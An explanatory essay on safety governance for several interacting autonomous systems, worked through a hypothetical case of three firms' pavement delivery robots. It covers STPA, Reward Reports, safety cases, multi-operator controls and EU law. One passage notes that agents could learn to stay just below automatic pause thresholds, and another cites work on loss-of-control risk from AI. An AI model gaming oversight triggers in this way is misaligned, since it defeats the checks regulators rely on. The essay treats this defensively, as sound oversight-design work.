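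In a hypothetical example, three firms run 200 delivery robots at walking pace on a city's pavements. Firm A has 90, firm B 70 and firm C 40.

### From losses to constraints

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) summarises the four steps of the analysis. Analysts start with losses, the outcomes that people want to prevent. In the city, these include injuries to pedestrians and people being unable to get along the pavement. Analysts then identify hazards, which are conditions that lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. A robot closer to someone than its stopping distance is a hazard. So is a pavement with less than 1.2 metres clear, assumed here to be the width a wheelchair user needs.

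Analysts also have to decide what to include in the system. If firm A studies only its own 90 robots, it may never consider whether the pavement is passable.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The city sets permit conditions, each firm's dispatch software sends robots to addresses, and each robot controls its own wheels. Each level reports back to the one above it. Each controller relies on a model of what it controls, and *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that this model may be wrong.

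Analysts then take each command and consider four ways it could be unsafe. A robot's command to stop can cause either loss.

| Problem with the stop | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A child steps out and the robot drives on | Injury |
| Unsafe in that place | The robot stops across a dropped kerb, leaving a wheelchair user in the road | Injury and lost access |
| Too late | The robot brakes when the child is already too close | Injury |
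| Too long | The robot waits in a narrow spot for a customer | Lost access |

The last step is to work out how these situations could arise and write constraints to prevent them. To protect individuals, every robot must be able to stop within the clear space ahead. A robot with speed *v*, reaction time *ρ* and braking deceleration *b* needs a distance of *vρ* + *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. A robot that travels at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² needs about 1 metre. An inspector can test this constraint on a single robot.

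The collective constraint is that robots from all three firms together may block a street for no more than three minutes in any hour. A limit on each robot would not achieve this. Suppose no robot may block the pavement for more than 30 seconds at a time, and each delivery on the High Street blocks it for 20 seconds. Every robot complies, but ten deliveries in an hour, one after another, block the pavement for more than three minutes.

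| Firm | Stops in a busy hour | Time blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 min 40 s |
| B | 6 | 2 min |
| C | 4 | 1 min 20 s |
| All three | 18 | 6 min |

Every robot obeys the 30-second rule, and each firm records less than three minutes of blockage. But if the stops don't overlap, the street is blocked for twice the limit.

### Extending the analysis to several systems

Thomas includes interactions between systems among the causes that STPA can find, but the basic method does little to address how controllers share work. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory*, set out a framework to fill this gap. The extension STPA-Teaming examines combinations of commands from several controllers, including cases where no controller acts or where two controllers both have authority.

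In the busy hour, each firm's dispatcher can send its robots to the High Street or hold them back, which makes eight combinations. The street stays within the limit if only one firm sends robots, but any two together exceed it. Even B and C, the smallest pair, block it for 3 minutes 20 seconds. Four of the eight combinations are therefore unsafe, although no firm's decision is unsafe by itself. If analysts considered whether each of 200 robots was moving or stopped, they would face 2²⁰⁰ combinations and would have to group similar cases.

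Engineers are still developing these methods. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*, use a related extension for people who work with autonomous machines. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the risk that people lose control of AI. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) cites a study of a four-wheel-drive system in which STPA was much faster than the alternatives, though this doesn't show that it prevents more accidents. Rival delivery firms, unlike a team, don't share a goal, so analysts must also ask what each firm would gain by breaking a constraint.

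### Choosing measures, baselines and triggers

A constraint is of little use unless someone checks it and knows when to act.

| | Individual goal | Collective goal |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Every robot can stop within the clear space ahead | All robots together block a street for at most 3 minutes an hour |
| Measure | Injuries per 100,000 deliveries | Minutes an hour with less than 1.2 metres clear, from street cameras |
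| Baseline | Injuries caused by human couriers making similar deliveries | The same street before the robots, adjusted for changes on similar streets without them |
| Trigger for review | Any contact between a robot and a person | Robots add more than 2 minutes an hour on three days in a week |

The adjustment matters because bins and café tables block pavements too. Suppose blocked time on the High Street rises from two minutes an hour to nine, while on a similar street without robots it rises from two to three. The robots then account for about six of the seven extra minutes.

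The trigger is set below the limit so that the city can act early. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) has a chapter on such leading indicators, which warn of growing risk before an accident.

The firms can learn more about injuries by combining their data. Suppose human couriers injure one person per 100,000 deliveries, and each robot makes 15 deliveries a day. By the rule of three, 300,000 deliveries without an injury would show with 95% confidence that robots are safer. Together, the three fleets would reach that number in 100 days, while firm C alone would need 500. But combined figures could hide one dangerous fleet, so any contact with a person also triggers a review of the firm involved.

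### Reward Reports

These choices need a permanent record, especially if the dispatch software keeps learning. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document with six parts. Nathan Lambert, who stated the two goals of preventing individual harm and unwanted social change, co-wrote the paper.

| Part | What it records | Possible entry for firm A |
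|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when, and how to contact them | Firm A's dispatch team; trial began in March |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, and known failures | Rewards fast delivery; staff also watch blocked time |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected and how they can object | Pedestrians can complain to the council |
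| Implementation | How the reward, data and algorithm work | Loses a point for each minute of delay; retrained weekly |
| Evaluation | Tests, and how well they predict real behaviour | Simulated with firm A's robots only |
| System maintenance | Review dates, triggers and a log of changes | Monthly review, plus the two triggers above |

The evaluation entry would alert a careful reader to a problem, because firm A never simulated its rivals' robots.

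The older model card describes a trained model and its performance. Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new card after every update would not be enough. Model cards don't explain why the designers chose a learning system, what they expected of it, or what evidence would prove them wrong. A Reward Report's changelog links each revision to the reason for it and to what the designers previously believed.

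The report also covers three kinds of feedback. A robot uses control feedback when it brakes for a child. The firm uses behaviour feedback when it retrains its dispatcher on last week's deliveries. Exogenous feedback occurs when the robots change their surroundings in a way the designers may not have modelled, for example if shoppers start avoiding the High Street because of them. Lambert's concern about society mostly involves this last kind.

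Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the format with a hypothetical system that smooths traffic near a freeway exit in Oakland, California. A central program advises connected cars on lanes and acceleration, and the state transport department, Caltrans, manages it. The program's reward at each moment is

25 − |25 − *v*| − 0.1 Σ max(1 − *hᵢ*, 0),

where *v* is the overall speed of traffic in metres per second and *hᵢ* is the time headway of connected car *i* in seconds. At 20 metres per second, with two cars following at 0.6 seconds and the rest at a second or more, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.08 = 19.92.

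Readers can see from the formula how it balances speed against spacing. Below the target speed, one extra metre per second adds as much reward as the spacing penalty for ten cars with no headway subtracts. Training would still strongly discourage crashes, because a crash ends the simulation and forfeits later rewards, but a safety engineer might ask for a heavier spacing penalty.

The imaginary changelog begins in October 2020 with a version for simulations only. The next entry, in January 2021, records a trial on the real road and an agreement by Caltrans and the cities of Oakland and Berkeley to meet about every six weeks. The program then performs worse than predicted, and engineers find that the simulated road was too short for traffic waves to form. They extend it from 500 to 800 metres.

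Later entries record that the program slows diesel vehicles and that residents of neighbouring Emeryville have complained about new traffic. The reward included neither effect. By version 0.6 there is a task force on diesel vehicles but no solution, so the report helps people notice a problem but doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it.

Its triggers vary in strictness. A collision or near miss is grounds for a review, but for many other changes Caltrans and the cities have to agree on what counts as significant. Numerical triggers, like those for the delivery robots, make a review harder to delay.

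Evidence of adoption is limited. Gilbert and colleagues' other examples cover Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, the game-playing program MuZero and the film recommender MovieLens. They worked with Meta's designers on the chatbot's report, and they maintain a public collection of reports that is open to contributions. These examples show that people can complete a Reward Report, but they do not show that a company would keep updating one when the entries were embarrassing.

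In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), Gilbert, Dean and colleagues want Reward Reports to become part of outside oversight wherever learning systems could endanger people. They also want the designers of these systems to become more like civil engineers, whose qualifications public authorities can certify.

### Safety cases

A Reward Report records decisions and results, but someone still has to judge whether the system is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Britain's offshore oil industry formally adopted safety cases after the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion.

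Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, using a notation from the University of York, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and the evidence at the bottom. The main claim might be that the robots are acceptably safe on the High Street. One supporting claim is that each robot can stop in time, which firm A can support with brake tests. Another is that all the fleets together leave the pavement passable, which firm A cannot show from its own data.

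*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from safety to ethics. Its template requires evidence that a system benefits people, does no unjustified harm, respects human autonomy, and distributes benefits and risks fairly. Transparency supports all four claims. Under the template, a use is acceptable if nobody it affects could reasonably object.

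This is stricter than adding up gains and losses. The robots' 3,000 deliveries a day might save a lot of time overall, but a wheelchair user who never orders anything could still object to waiting behind them. But "reasonably" is hard to define, because almost any change to a street has opponents. Porter and colleagues warn against working through the template mechanically and want affected people to help write each case. Their own example, a robotaxi service in a city centre, is hypothetical.

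### One operator or several

Who can act on the argument depends on who runs the systems. The framework that Reid and colleagues prepared for the Australian government in August 2026 sorts controls on that basis. It covers agents built on language models, but much of it also suits delivery robots. It does not commit the government to any policy.

| Task | One operator | Several operators under shared rules |
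|---|---|---|
| Exchange information | Set a fixed format for messages | Also agree on what each term means |
| Test the whole system | Run all its agents together and introduce faults | Require every operator to join shared tests |
| Trace a failure | Keep one log that identifies each agent | Link signed logs through a shared identity system |
| Protect a shared resource | Cap its own agents' use | Enforce quotas or prices for everyone |
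| Stop a failure | Shut down its own agents | Slow or pause all agents automatically |

Agreement on terms is important because agents can interpret the same data differently. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, and the supplier's agent reads the data as 18 crates for 3 July. Delivery firms could similarly disagree about whether a pavement counts as blocked when nobody is waiting to pass.

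If firm A owned all 200 robots, it could send fewer to the High Street. With three firms, if A held back, it would lose business to B and C. Reid and colleagues expect voluntary restraint to fail for this reason, so they put limits in the shared environment. The three-minute limit allows nine 20-second stops an hour. If these were divided roughly by fleet size, firm A would get four, B three and C two, half as many as each makes now. The city could run a booking system that refuses a tenth stop.

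This advice conflicts with Reward Reports. Reid and colleagues want to hide the readings that trigger an automatic pause, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. A Reward Report makes its triggers public so that outsiders can check them. The city could publish its limits but keep secret which hours it will check.

Some agents meet on the open internet, where no authority sets common rules. Their operators can restrict what the agents do or join voluntary schemes for identity and reputation. The delivery robots are easier to govern because the city controls the pavement.

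### Systemic risk in European law

The European Union has two laws that require companies to consider risks to society as well as to individual users. One of them, the Digital Services Act, places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess systemic risks, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and public health. They must then reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

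Each company assesses its own service, but the Act also addresses effects that no company can see alone. If a serious risk involves several large platforms, the European Commission can invite them to write a joint code of conduct. Approved researchers can obtain internal data to study systemic risks.

The AI Act sets separate duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The maker must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft or attack, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. A group of small pricing programs could raise prices across a whole market even if each was far below the 10²⁵ threshold.

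Neither set of duties would cover the robots on the High Street. The delivery firms are not giant platforms. If their robots used a very capable model, the duties would fall on the model's maker, which doesn't decide how many robots enter a street. The city would have to put the three-minute limit in its permits.

### Competition and paperwork

A city that collects data from every firm can see how all of them use the street, but sharing that data among the firms creates a legal problem. A competition authority could also treat a deal between the three firms to divide the nine stops as an illegal agreement to restrict supply. The risk is much lower if the city sets the total number of stops, allocates them and keeps each firm's data from its rivals.

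The city's allocation can still distort competition. A quota based on fleet size gives a new firm nothing and encourages existing firms to buy robots they won't use. An auction would let newcomers in, but the largest firm might buy every stop. The city could prevent that by capping each firm's share, though a low cap might exclude the most efficient firm.

Another objection is that companies may write the documents without making their systems safer. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise and had missed serious dangers. Reward Reports could fail in the same way, particularly if the people who write them also decide whether the system may keep operating.

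Testing the oversight is a partial answer. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known faults among the decisions that human reviewers check, then measuring how many the reviewers catch. The city could arrange for robots to block a quiet street for more than two minutes an hour on three days, and see whether anyone calls a review. A booking system that refuses the tenth stop would also help, because it works even if nobody reads the report.

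### Who decides which changes are unwanted

The three-minute limit depends on a value judgment. An engineer can calculate that each extra minute allows three more stops an hour, but not whether those deliveries are worth the obstruction. An elected council has a better claim to decide that than the delivery firms do, because it answers to pedestrians as well as customers. It should still consult wheelchair users, who may be too few to influence an election.

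*AI Development for the Public Interest* offers questions for such a discussion. They come from five "abstraction traps", mistakes that engineers make when they simplify a social problem to fit their tools. The paper recommends starting with the most basic question:

- Solutionism: is a technical solution worth building? Parcel lockers might do the job without robots.
- Ripple effect: how will people react? Some may stop using the High Street.
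- Formalism: do the numbers represent what matters? Ten blocked seconds may be trivial for one person and dangerous for another who has to step into traffic.
- Portability: do the tools suit this place? A rule that works on wide suburban pavements may fail in an old town centre.
- Framing: does the analysis include everyone involved? People who never order deliveries still use the pavement.

These questions could change what the city measures. If wheelchair users stopped going to the High Street, contacts and complaints might fall and the figures would look better. The city should therefore also count wheelchair users there, and call a review if their number falls by, say, 10% compared with similar streets.

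In his Interconnects essay, Lambert expected rules for autonomous systems to develop less through planning and more through learning from mistakes. He compared this to US drug regulation, which grew as officials responded to one failure after another. He thought that trying to fix every concern in advance would probably stifle innovation, but he also wanted engineers to make better decisions early so that the rules would not be left to policymakers who knew less about the technology.

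Aviation and finance partly support his argument, since regulators clarified that pilots should follow TCAS after the Überlingen collision and introduced price bands after the 2010 flash crash. But the history of drug regulation also supports more caution. In 1937, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Congress responded the next year by requiring manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

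Lambert's approach is also much weaker for slow changes, which may never produce a failure that forces anyone to act. The city could make the robot permits expire, perhaps after two years, and require the council to review the pedestrian counts before voting on renewal. Residents would then get a decision on the changes to their streets even if no robot had ever hurt anyone.
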